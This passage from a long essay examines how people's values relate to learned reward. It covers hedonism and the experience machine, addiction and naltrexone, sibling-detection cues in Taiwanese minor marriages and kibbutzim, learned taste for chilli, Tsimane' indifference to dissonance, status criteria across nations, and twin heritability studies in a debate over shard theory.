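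The machine offered far more pleasure in both versions, so a defender of the pleasure hypothesis still has to explain the 58%, even if life without family and friends would be less pleasant and the machine more appealing by comparison. The survey is limited, however, because respondents were asked what would be best for people, not what they wanted.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein also defends hedonism, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire not to plug into the experience machine. The thought of plugging in may also be distressing, so people might refuse in order to avoid that distress, even if plugging in would make them happier later. But most people who refuse are not aware of seeking pleasure, so the theory has to rely on unconscious desires, for which there is little independent evidence.

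A different kind of hedonism is easier to defend. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the philosopher Moritz Schlick with the view that people act on the pleasure they take now in the thought of a future event. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* defends a related view, that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it. A mother might therefore refuse the machine because she takes pleasure in the thought of her real children flourishing. The pleasure explains why that thought motivates her, but she wants her children to flourish. This kind of hedonism is compatible with the object hypothesis, and Schlick's version resembles Byrnes's account of valence.

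### Avoiding a drug because it is rewarding

Byrnes's main example in *Reward Function Design* is that many people refuse an addictive drug, even though it would produce a strong reward, because they do not want to become addicted. In Byrnes's terms, they act on the value they have learned to give to taking the drug, rather than on the reward it would bring.

Suppose Maya has never taken heroin. When she thinks of trying it, the concept "feeling high" contributes a value of 4 and "becoming addicted" contributes −10. The total is −6, so she declines. If the drug would produce a reward of 20, her prediction is too low by 26, but she would learn this only by taking it. If she took one dose and learned at a rate of 0.5, the value of taking heroin would rise by 13, from −6 to 7. She can therefore keep declining a drug that would produce a high reward, because the reward can't change the value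 she has learned unless she takes the drug.

Some people with addictions take medicines that change the reward itself. Naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids, and disulfiram makes people ill if they drink alcohol. Byrnes compares taking such a medicine to editing your own reward function so that it matches your values.

Some people refuse heroin or take naltrexone, which is good evidence against the idea that people always pursue the largest reward within reach. It is weaker evidence against the pleasure hypothesis. Addiction makes many people miserable, so someone who cared only about pleasure over a lifetime might make the same choices.

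A better test would be a drug that brought lasting pleasure without the harm. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about an imaginary "experience pill" of roughly this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% favoured taking the pill and 29% favoured plugging into an experience machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in contact with the world, so they could enjoy the pleasure and keep their friends. Both hypotheses can explain why the pill was more popular than the machine, but the pleasure hypothesis has more trouble explaining why nearly half still did not favour it.

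Avoiding a drug may not feel like a struggle. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, recalls watching over a stranger's new computer in a nearly deserted building. He needed a computer and could easily have taken this one, but he felt no temptation. Noggle thinks people have a mechanism that removes the motivation to do something disastrous or repugnant, whereas someone resisting another doughnut still feels the urge to eat it. If he is right, it is sometimes misleading to say that people "overrule" a reward, because the motivation to seek it disappears before they have to resist it.

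### People who do pursue the reward

Noggle also describes a former neighbour with a spouse, a young child and a nice home, who went to jail for embezzlement. While on day release for work, the man was caught using and dealing the opioid OxyContin. He received a prison sentence of four to twenty years, and his family lost their house.

Such cases are not typical. Noggle discusses studies of addicted pilots and physicians who knew they would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test. Between 80% and 90% stayed off drugs. The rest did not, even though they had put years into their careers, so learned values evidently do not always outweigh the desire for drugs.

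It is less clear that these people were pursuing pleasure. If Robinson and Berridge are right, repeated drug use can increase wanting without increasing liking. The philosopher Richard Holton contrasts this with wanting a garlic peeler, which you stop wanting once you find out that it doesn't work. Someone with an addiction may go on wanting a drug after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. This fits the object hypothesis, because the desire has attached to the drug and its cues, even though the person may wish it hadn't.

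Other drug users do seem to want the drug's effect. Noggle mentions people who deliberately cut down for a while to lower their tolerance. Someone who simply wanted to consume the drug would have no obvious reason to do this, but someone who wanted to feel more from each dose, or to spend less for the same effect, would.

### What counts as reward in a person?

Philosophers disagree about how to describe these cases partly because "reward" has two roles in theories of learning. It has to be a signal simple enough for innate circuitry to produce, but it is also supposed to be what an agent is ultimately trying to get. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls this the "puzzle of reward". If the innate signal plays both roles, then love and science are only ways of triggering it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly.

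Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) makes the reward signal part of a theory of desire. In his view, to desire something is to have a brain reward system that treats it as a reward, meaning that the system uses it to drive a particular kind of learning. On this account, neither pleasure nor motivation is essential to desire. For example, Schroeder thinks mild depression reduces pleasure more than desire. A person still desires the object, such as a child's happiness, and not the reward signal.

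Addictive drugs release dopamine directly and bypass the process that normally stops repeated rewards from strengthening a motivation further. Schroeder concludes that the resulting motivation is not a true desire, or is much stronger than the desire behind it. On this theory, someone who takes naltrexone is acting on real desires, such as keeping a job, against a different kind of force. This fits how alien a craving can feel, but it also implies that a person desperate for heroin may barely desire it. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, argue instead that addictive desires are the same kind of desire as many ordinary ones, but that people acquire them differently, which affects their strength.

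*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) proposes a change that may help. Desiring something now means that the reward system predicts it will be rewarding, whether or not the system treats it as a reward when it comes. A person taking naltrexone gets little reward from heroin, but their reward system may still predict one, so on this view they still desire it.

The neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed a different approach in 2019. As de Font-Reaulx describes it, reward is the achievement of goals that people have acquired, such as seeing their children flourish. This easily explains why someone whose goal is to stay sober finds no reward in the prospect of a drink, but not why drinking can strengthen a craving in someone whose goal is to quit. De Font-Reaulx adds that the goals were supposed to give learning its target, but people must also learn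 the goals, and that learning needs a target of its own.

De Font-Reaulx's own theory treats reward signals as evidence about "basic value", the quantity that the mind is trying to maximise. Similarly, you use signals from your eyes to judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not the signals.

In the mathematical version, the mind considers several hypotheses, θ, about what has basic value. It assigns each one a probability, b(θ), and estimates the value of an option as:

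V = Σ b(θ)u(θ)

Here u(θ) is the option's basic value if hypothesis θ is true. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 0.2 chance that taking heroin has a value of 10 and a 0.8 chance that it has a value of −10. Her estimate is −6. If she then takes it and feels wonderful, what she should conclude depends on how she interprets the feeling:

- She may assume that good things produce such a feeling 90% of the time and bad things only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that heroin is good rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and her estimate rises to about 3.8.
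- She may know that heroin produces the feeling whether or not it is good for her. The feeling is then equally likely on both hypotheses, so her estimate stays at −6.

The theory explains why a person might refuse a reward they know is misleading, much as they might discount an optical illusion. Under this theory, reasoning can also change a desire directly. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

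But knowing that a reward is misleading does not reliably protect people. Some physicians become addicted to drugs even though they understand what drugs do to the brain. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also estimate basic value, but only if the reward signal is accurate on average. If basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, a person would learn the wrong values. This could describe addiction, but the theory does not yet predict when people will discount a misleading signal and when they will learn from it.

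It is also hard to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its effect on motivation and does not claim that it corresponds to anything in the world. A man could organise his life around holiness even if holiness did not exist. When a reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested a similar distinction, between reward as the thing people seek and reward as only evidence of it, Byrnes replied that people's feelings about their innate drives fit neither view well.

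### Why learning pulls values back toward reward

No single hypothesis fits every desire. The pleasure hypothesis explains well why someone wants a hot bath, or why a drug user cuts down to restore the drug's effect. The object hypothesis better explains attachments to particular people and projects, as well as cravings that outlast the pleasure. The signal hypothesis describes people's actual aims poorly, but it may describe what they would come to pursue if learning continued long enough.

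Suppose a friend's stories lead you to value volunteering at an animal shelter at 8, but each visit brings a reward of only 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 5 after one visit and eventually settles at 2. Byrnes notes that, with unlimited time in a small and fully explored environment, most algorithms of this kind produce an agent that maximises reward. The object and signal hypotheses would then predict the same choices about familiar things and differ only over plans the agent had never tried.

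Byrnes calls too much of this adjustment "over-sculpting". People escape some of it by avoiding experiences that would change their values, as Maya does. He thinks innate circuitry also protects compassion. He imagines a powerful being who offers him a series of buttons, each of which harms distant aliens in return for some benefit, without anyone ever knowing. He presses the first, which puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV, but refuses a later one that would destroy a planet of billions and buy his spouse a bubble tea.

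An agent that learned only from outside consequences might become more willing to press each new button, since pressing had always benefited it. Byrnes thinks that the aliens' suffering, like a friend's, is punishing to think about, and that it remains punishing because the predictor involved learns only when other people are physically present. He admits that this account is oversimplified. An imagined refusal is also weak evidence of what people would do after years of profiting from small cruelties.

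Byrnes does not propose a similar safeguard for a love of gardening. If the garden stopped being rewarding but photographs of it kept winning praise, his account implies that the gardener would gradually come to care more about the photographs.

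## How precise is the attachment, judging by its mistakes?

Mistakes are easier to count in feelings about kinship than in a love of gardening. Whether two people share a parent does not depend on how they feel about each other, but nobody can say exactly what a love of gardening should attach to. Researchers can compare the people we treat as siblings with our actual siblings, and they have also measured some of the cues that seem to produce sibling feelings.

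Recognising siblings has two evolutionary advantages. Helping a sibling can spread genes that the two of you share, and avoiding sex with one lowers the risk of having children who inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. But you cannot see genes, so innate circuitry has to rely on indirect cues.

### Two cues for a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed two such cues. The first is seeing your mother care for a newborn, who is almost certainly your brother or sister. The second is the number of years you live with another child while growing up. Younger siblings have to rely on the second cue because they were not yet alive when their mother was nursing the older ones.

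Lieberman and colleagues argue that genes must specify these cues, because a person would already have to know who their relatives were to learn which cues go with kinship. In their model, the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, and this estimate affects both generosity and sexual interest.

More than 600 people answered their questionnaires. Of these, 154 students reported how many favours they had done each of their siblings in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. Another group ranked how wrong 19 acts were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister the participants did not know. The table shows the correlation between each response and shared years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect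 one.

| Response | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, as ranked by both sexes | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, as rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who lacked the newborn cue helped a sibling more and felt more aversion the longer they had lived together. For people who had the cue, time spent living together made no clear difference, and the responses were high even towards siblings they had lived with only briefly. Without the cue, it took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to produce the same response.

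Moral opposition to incest rose with the years people had spent with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one. A general effect of living in a stable or traditional family would not explain this difference. A more serious concern than family background is that Lieberman and colleagues did not measure the newborn cue directly. They assumed that people had seen it if they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a mother.

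Among younger siblings, years of living together predicted aversion to incest even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about kinship, and those beliefs did not improve the prediction. The beliefs did have a clear effect of their own on helping, while years of living together had only a marginal one. In two small samples, of 22 and 16 pairs, people who had lived longer with an older step- or adoptive sibling helped that sibling more and felt more disgust at the thought of sex with them. The aversion can therefore attach to someone a person knows is unrelated.

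Later studies mostly support the effect on helping. In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) found evidence for both cues in six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Seeing one's father care for a newborn had no effect. The evidence on aversion is less consistent. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years spent with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of what Lieberman and colleagues had found.

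### Brides who grew up with their husbands

If the brain relies on such cues, it should make mistakes when unrelated children grow up together. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. Researchers have used two unusual customs to test this.

One was the "minor marriage", common in China until the mid-twentieth century, in which a family adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her as a future wife for their son. Many of these girls nursed from their future mother-in-law. *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, by the anthropologist Arthur Wolf, draws on records of more than 20,000 marriages in Taiwan. Women who had joined their husband's family at an early age had a 40% lower fertility rate than women who first met their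 husbands as adults, and were three times as likely to divorce. In reports Wolf collected from relatives and neighbours about 551 women, wives who had grown up with their husbands were more than twice as likely to have had affairs.

The effect depended on the girl's age when she arrived. Girls who arrived before their first birthday later had about 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who arrived at three and 266 at nine. The boy's age made no difference unless he was at least eight years older. According to Sznycer and colleagues, the two cues can explain this pattern. An older boy would often have seen his mother nursing the baby, so he had the newborn cue whatever his age, whereas the girl had to rely on shared years.

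Critics have offered other explanations. One is that minor marriages had low status, but this was true of all of them, so it cannot easily explain why the girl's age mattered. Another is that families may have treated adopted girls harshly, and a girl adopted younger would have endured this for longer. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* is evidence against severe neglect, though children can survive and still be unhappy. Dwight Read argues that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only when it was time to marry, so the marriage seemed to break the ordinary incest taboo.

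Shor and Simchai (2009) point out in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average. Growing up together seems to have reduced their attraction without eliminating it.

### Were kibbutz children like siblings?

The other custom comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, collective farming communities in which children of the same age ate, slept and washed together in a children's house. They usually saw their parents for only two to four hours a day. Joseph Shepher studied one kibbutz in 1971 and found no sexual activity between members of the same group, according to an abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*. He also examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Only 14 couples, or 0.5%, came from the same group, although Shepher had calculated that about 4% would be expected in small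 groups. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

This evidence for Westermarck is weaker than it looks, because marriage is a poor measure of attraction. Most young people left for the army and met other partners there. John Hartung reanalysed the figures in 1985 and concluded that marriages within groups were about as common as expected by chance, given how many other partners were available.

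Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with the same group from birth until at least age six. A third had felt strongly attracted to at least one member of the group, and another fifth had felt moderately attracted. Most of the others had been indifferent, and only two described anything like aversion. Attraction was much more common among the men (24 of 32) than among the women (8 of 28), many of whom had found boys their own age immature.

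Yet only three of the 60 had had consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and many remembered disapproval from adults. Shor and Simchai conclude that social pressure explains the avoidance better than an innate aversion.

Three objections followed:

- Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell argued that many of the interviewees had grown up when children were beginning to spend more time with their families. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai replied that they had included only people who had slept in the children's house until at least the age of six.
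- Markus Rantala and Urszula Marcinkowska suggested that interviewees might have exaggerated their feelings to please the interviewer. Shor and Simchai had argued that people were more likely to hide such feelings, because kibbutz society disapproved of them.
- The interviews included no comparison with attraction to people outside the group. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, accepts this criticism, which leaves open the possibility that growing up together weakened attraction.

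A 2012 survey of 49 people by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel seemed to contradict the interviews. On a scale from −10 to 10, men's average attraction to women from their group was about −2 in one sample and −1.4 in the other, and they were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer. But an average can hide attraction to one person. A man who scores one woman at 5 and five others at −4 has an average of −2.5, yet Shor and Simchai would have counted him as attracted. The women's answers were also the opposite of what Westermarck predicted, because they found sex more appealing with men they had lived with for longer.

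The kibbutz results fit the two-cue model poorly. Many of these children lived together for 18 years, which should have been enough to make up for the missing newborn cue. Lieberman and colleagues could reply that shared years count only when children live together under their parents' care, but this would need separate evidence. The model also has trouble explaining brothers and sisters in kibbutzim. They lived in different children's houses and rarely saw their mother nursing a younger child, but they still felt far more aversion to sex with each other than with members of their group. Something else must have helped them identify their siblings, such as smell, the incest taboo, or knowing they were related.

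### Siblings who meet as adults

The opposite mistake should occur when siblings grow up apart. Because they haven't had the cues, they may meet as adults without the usual aversion. In *Post-adoption incest and phenotypic matching* (1995), Maurice Greenberg and Roland Littlewood describe sexual feelings between relatives who had traced each other after adoption, following changes in British law. Some described searching for attachment, then feeling that they recognised themselves in the other person.

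Such attraction clearly happens, but nobody knows how often. Damn Interesting's *Too Close for Comfort* says that, according to Greenberg and Littlewood, it affects up to half of reunions. But they studied just over 40 cases in which attraction had already occurred, so their sample cannot show how common it is. According to Elephant Journal, Britain's Post-Adoption Centre gave the Guardian a similar estimate in 2003, which included even temporary attraction, but people who seek help from such an agency are probably not typical.

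The cases are also hard to interpret. A missing aversion would explain why nothing prevents attraction, but not why the attraction is sometimes so intense. The intensity may come from the emotion of the reunion or from people's tendency to like those who resemble them. The evidence supports little more than the claim that kinship alone does not guarantee aversion.

### Cuckoos, enemies and pets

Other animals can also exploit a crude cue. Sznycer and colleagues note that many birds treat any chick in their nest as their own. This usually works because other birds' chicks rarely get into the nest, but a cuckoo can lay its egg there and leave the hosts to raise its young.

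The cuckoo chick may even be better at getting fed than the hosts' own chicks. It begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, which keeps the hosts bringing food. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that some birds would rather sit on an oversized artificial egg than on one of their own. If a drive responds more strongly to larger or louder cues, the real target may not produce the strongest response.

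Compassion is harder to assess because people disagree about whom it should include. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, which lets someone pity a friend but enjoy an enemy's pain, may be useful when the enemy is dangerous. But it can also respond to differences that hardly matter, such as which baseball team a person supports.

Compassion can also spread to pets and fictional characters. Byrnes's hypothesis plausibly explains this. A dog's face may be similar enough to a human one to trigger a crude face detector, and a novel can activate the reader's concept of grief though no one is grieving. Readers know that the character does not exist, but their innate circuits receive no signal of this. Such compassion is probably a mistake if the standard is whether it helps a person's genes survive, but few people who love a dog would call that love a mistake.

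### Four kinds of error

We can sort these misfires by how the drive's actual target differs from the one it evolved to track.

| Error | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: a substitute takes the place of the real thing | A gosling follows a boot | Changed environment |
| Too broad: the drive includes extra targets | Aversion to an adoptive sibling; grief for a fictional character | Mostly changed environment |
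| Too narrow: the drive misses real targets | No aversion to a sibling raised elsewhere | Changed environment |
| Exploitable: another animal supplies the cue for its own benefit | Birds feed a cuckoo chick | Crude cue |

A single case can fit more than one row. The cuckoo's hosts, for example, respond too broadly, and the cuckoo benefits from it.

Each of these errors requires an imperfect cue, since a detector that responded to kinship itself would also work in a kibbutz. The last column therefore depends on whether the cue also fails in the conditions where it evolved. Minor marriages and adoption agencies are recent inventions, as is contraception, which lets people satisfy a sexual drive without having children. But cuckoos have long been fooling other birds. Their hosts could avoid the mistake by rejecting any unusual egg, but would then sometimes throw out their own.

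Paternal half-siblings are a less obvious case of a crude cue. Sznycer and colleagues think separation and remarriage were fairly common among our ancestors, so a cue from the father would have been useful. They found no sign of one, so people may always have had trouble recognising their father's children with another woman as siblings, unless they lived with them.

### How often do the cues work?

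Nobody has measured how often the sibling cues pick out the wrong person in ordinary families, but we can make a rough estimate. Lieberman and colleagues note that people's reports of their kinship are genetically correct in 95–98% of cases in populations like theirs. The research they cite concerns children whose father is not the man the family believes him to be, and these children are still half-siblings of their mother's other children. So where mothers raise their own babies, a rule that treated every newborn in a mother's care as a sibling would probably be right more than 95% of the time.

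The aversion is also very common. On a disgust scale from 0 to 12, women rated sexual contact with a brother 11.7 on average, and men rated contact with a sister 11.1. The incest taboo may partly explain these high ratings. The cues predict how strongly someone will respond much less accurately, since even the highest correlation in Lieberman and colleagues' results, 0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in helping.

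The same cues can fail just as regularly in a different environment. When Wolf began his fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had made "minor marriages", in which a girl was raised by her future husband's family. A girl who joined the family as a baby spent her whole childhood with the boy, as she would have with an older brother, but she was supposed to marry him.

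## Why does the same drive settle on different things in different people and cultures?

Marriage customs can change whom a person grows up to see as a sibling without changing the drive involved. People also differ in what they like to eat, what music they enjoy and what they admire. If Ana loves hot chilli and Ben hates it, the difference could have at least four causes.

| Source of variation | How it could explain Ana and Ben | How to test it |
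|---|---|---|
| Strength of the drive | The burn hurts Ben more, or Ana gets more enjoyment from strong sensations | Compare people with the same upbringing |
| Experience | Ana has eaten chilli every day since she was two | Compare people who have eaten different amounts |
| Available concepts | Ana thinks of the burn as part of a good salsa, and Ben thinks of it as an injury | Check whether people without the taste can make the distinction |
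| Social reward | Ana's family praised her for eating it | See whether the taste forms when nobody else cares |

These sources often occur together. A family that serves chilli every day gives a child experience of it and probably some encouragement as well.

### Learning to enjoy a burn

Chilli is a good test because people start out disliking it. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes it spicy, activates a nerve receptor that also responds to heat, so the brain receives a pain signal. Rozin and Schiller (1980) used interviews, observations and measurements in Mexico and the United States to study how people come to like it (*The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*).

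*Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (2022), a review of 38 articles, reports that chilli appealed to 88% of Mexican participants, aged 4 to 56, and 68% of American participants, aged 17 to 25. The Mexicans ate it at least three times a day, and the Americans ate it 2.6 times a week on average.

Rozin and Schiller concluded that people who like chilli enjoy the same burning sensation that puts others off. In Berridge and Robinson's terms, these people's liking changes, not just their wanting. Differences in sensitivity do not seem to explain why some people like chilli and others don't. Mexican participants had slightly higher thresholds for chilli, but the difference was not statistically significant.

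Experience explains more. Mexican families gave young children small amounts of chilli and gradually increased the heat, and the children's preference for it grew between the ages of about two and nine. Rozin and Schiller thought that gradual exposure alone might be enough to create this preference. But 77% of the Mexican mothers believed that friends or siblings put pressure on children to eat chilli, so social reward may have contributed. Among the Americans, 46% of those who liked chilli said their parents had introduced them to it at home, compared with 6% of those who did not like it. But parents who cook with chilli may also pass on genes that make it easier to enjoy, which weakens this evidence for experience.

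Concepts may matter too. Rozin and Schiller suggested that people enjoy the burn of chilli partly because they know it is harmless, just as they enjoy a roller coaster. This could explain why Rozin found no pig or dog in the village that preferred chilli, as he recalls in WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015). However, pigs and dogs also have no family members encouraging them to eat it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of concepts from that of social reward.

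Disgust may follow a similar pattern. People who grew up with blue cheese or fermented fish often enjoy smells that others find revolting, but few people anywhere are comfortable around someone with a contagious disease. UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide* reports that spreading disease lowers a person's status in all 14 nations surveyed. This suggests a shared concern about infection, although status loss is only an indirect measure of disgust.

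### Can people hear dissonance without minding it?

Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. The frequencies of consonant notes tend to form simple ratios, such as 3 to 2. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested whether the preference for consonance is innate, as many scientists had assumed, by studying the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon whose music has no harmony.

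The researchers played sounds to 64 Tsimane' villagers, 26 residents of a small Bolivian town, 24 residents of La Paz and 48 Americans, who rated how pleasant each sound was on a four-point scale. The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, and the Bolivians in the town and city preferred them to a lesser degree. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Yet all the groups preferred laughter to gasps, and smooth tones to rough ones. (Roughness is the rapid beating you hear when two frequencies are close together.)

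A second study used harmonies made from recordings of Tsimane' songs, to test whether the earlier indifference was due to unfamiliar music. The 50 Tsimane' listeners still had no preference between consonant and dissonant versions, while 47 American musicians preferred the consonant ones even though they did not know the songs. The Tsimane' could also hear the relevant difference. When the researchers put some of a tone's component frequencies out of tune, so that it sounded like two notes instead of one, the Tsimane' noticed less reliably than the Americans but far more often than chance. Even the best at this task did not prefer consonance.

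*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) reports similar tests on 28 people in Boston and 31 Tsimane'. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect | Boston | Tsimane' |
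|---|---|---|
| Preferring laughter to gasps | 2.56 | 1.07 |
| Preferring smooth tones to rough ones | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Preferring consonant notes (synthetic) | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring consonant notes (sung) | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Mistaking two notes for one more often when they are consonant (synthetic) | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| Mistaking two notes for one more often when they are consonant (sung) | 0.20 | 0.47 |

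Both the Tsimane' and the Bostonians tended to hear two consonant notes as a single sound, but only the Bostonians found consonance more pleasant than dissonance. The Tsimane' could tell the two apart, and they did prefer some other sounds over others, so the difference most likely comes from experience of harmony.

To test whether experience affects the preference for consonance, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, compared Tsimane' people with different amounts of outside contact. They asked 107 villagers 16 questions about topics such as schooling, phones, trips to town and Christian hymns, and used the answers to divide them into two groups. The 55 people with more outside contact slightly preferred consonance, and the 52 with less contact showed no clear preference. Another 26 Tsimane', who had moved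 to a town, preferred consonance more strongly than the villagers did.

The comparison between villagers is less decisive than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups hardly differ. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found a significant difference in only one of three tests, and that test used single tones rather than chords or pairs of notes. Dividing the villagers by their answers about music gave much the same result as dividing them by their answers about money, travel and technology. The study therefore cannot show whether people came to like consonance by hearing it, by singing in church with friends, or through some other effect of contact with towns.

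*The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* points out that cultural differences do not rule out a shared biological basis for consonance and dissonance. The dislike of roughness is more likely to be innate than the preference for consonance, since it was about equally strong in villagers with more and less outside contact. But all these listeners had years of experience with sound, so they could have learned even this dislike.

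### What earns status?

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that prestige exists because people learn so much from one another. A novice hunter benefits from staying close to a skilled one and offers respect in return. The skilled hunter gains status without threatening anyone. On this account, people everywhere could share a tendency to admire skill, but admire hunters in one place and programmers in another.

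Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Status Criteria*, collected ratings from 2,751 people in 14 nations on how 240 characteristics affect a person's status. Many characteristics had similar effects everywhere, but Medical Xpress (2020) describes some exceptions. Practising witchcraft damaged a person's status in Zimbabwe and Eritrea but made almost no difference in Estonia, Russia or the United States. A good sense of humour raised status everywhere, but the effect was large in Poland, moderate in China, Japan and South Korea, and only slight in Eritrea.

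A correction to *Human Status Criteria* states that fidelity raises women's status more than men's. Before the correction, Medical Xpress had reported that it raises both equally.

The difference over witchcraft probably comes from people's concepts rather than from how much they care about status. People who believe a neighbour can cause illness by magic have a reason to avoid her that most Estonians don't have, though both groups may be equally afraid of being harmed.

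*Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) looked for a more general rule behind the ratings. In the study, 515 Americans judged whether each of the 240 characteristics made a person more able or willing to help or harm others. Being able and willing to help predicted status in the 14 nations much better than being able and willing to harm. This supports Henrich and Gil-White's emphasis on usefulness more than it supports theories in which people gain status mainly through fear.

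The survey may make cultures look more alike than they are. People in Poland and Japan can agree that a good sense of humour raises status while disagreeing about which jokes are funny. The survey also covered what earns status but not how much people want it, and a person may know what their neighbours admire yet have little interest in being admired.

### What can twins tell us?

Culture cannot easily explain why two sisters who grew up eating the same dinners disagree about chilli. Researchers use twins to estimate how much genetic differences contribute to such disagreements. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait is much more similar in identical twins, genes probably influence it. A simple estimate is:

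heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that comes from differences in their genes.

The 2022 review of chilli research describes two twin studies. In one, by Törnwall and colleagues, twins rated how pleasant they found spicy food. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.74. In the other, by Rozin and Millman, the correlations were 0.24 and −0.06, which gives an estimate of 0.60.

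Both heritability estimates are too high. Under the method's own assumptions, heritability can't be higher than the correlation between identical twins, but the first study's estimate was 0.74 and its correlation was only 0.62. Heritability can therefore be no more than about 0.62 in the first study and 0.24 in the second. Even these limits are uncertain, because the true correlation for identical twins in the first study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.79. Genes probably have some influence on who likes spicy food, but these studies cannot show how much.

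Genes may have this influence partly through personality. According to the review, people who enjoy chilli tend to score higher on sensation seeking, the desire for intense and unusual experiences. They may still feel the burn. Several studies found that regular chilli eaters perceive less of it, but others found almost no relationship between how often people eat chilli and how much burn they perceive.

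### Miller's case against learned values

Geoffrey Miller argues that twin research is a serious problem for shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how people learn values from simple rewards. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits, including social values and medical and physical characteristics. Other research puts the heritability of the main personality traits at about 40%. Miller thinks each of these personality traits reflects what a person finds rewarding. For example, extraverts value company more, and agreeable people value friendliness and compassion more.

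Miller makes three main claims:

- Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, even though they are abstract. Growing up in the same family often makes people only slightly more alike in these values.
- If genes merely set up a few rewards before birth and learning did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.
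- Genes affect the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. This contradicts the idea that genes influence values only through a few innate circuits elsewhere.

The evidence on age is more mixed than Miller suggests. A personality meta-analysis he cites, covering more than 21,000 sibling pairs, found that heritability fell slightly with age.

Turner, Pope and Byrnes accept that values are heritable, but they disagree with Miller about what this implies. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable, although evolution can hardly have built a circuit for algebra. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. Cannell adds that genes can also act through the body. For example, genes that make people tall make them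 more likely to do well at basketball and so to enjoy it, without encoding anything about basketball itself.

The rats bred for active exploration ran to the lever instead of the food tray. The lever was not part of any ancestor's environment, so genes must have influenced this choice through the way the rats learn.

Byrnes also expects heritability to rise with age if people learn from innate rewards. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing. As a sheltered child she never hears an authoritarian argument, so she has no such views. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to find ideas that suit her, and her genes have more opportunity to influence her views.

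### Why heritability cannot decide

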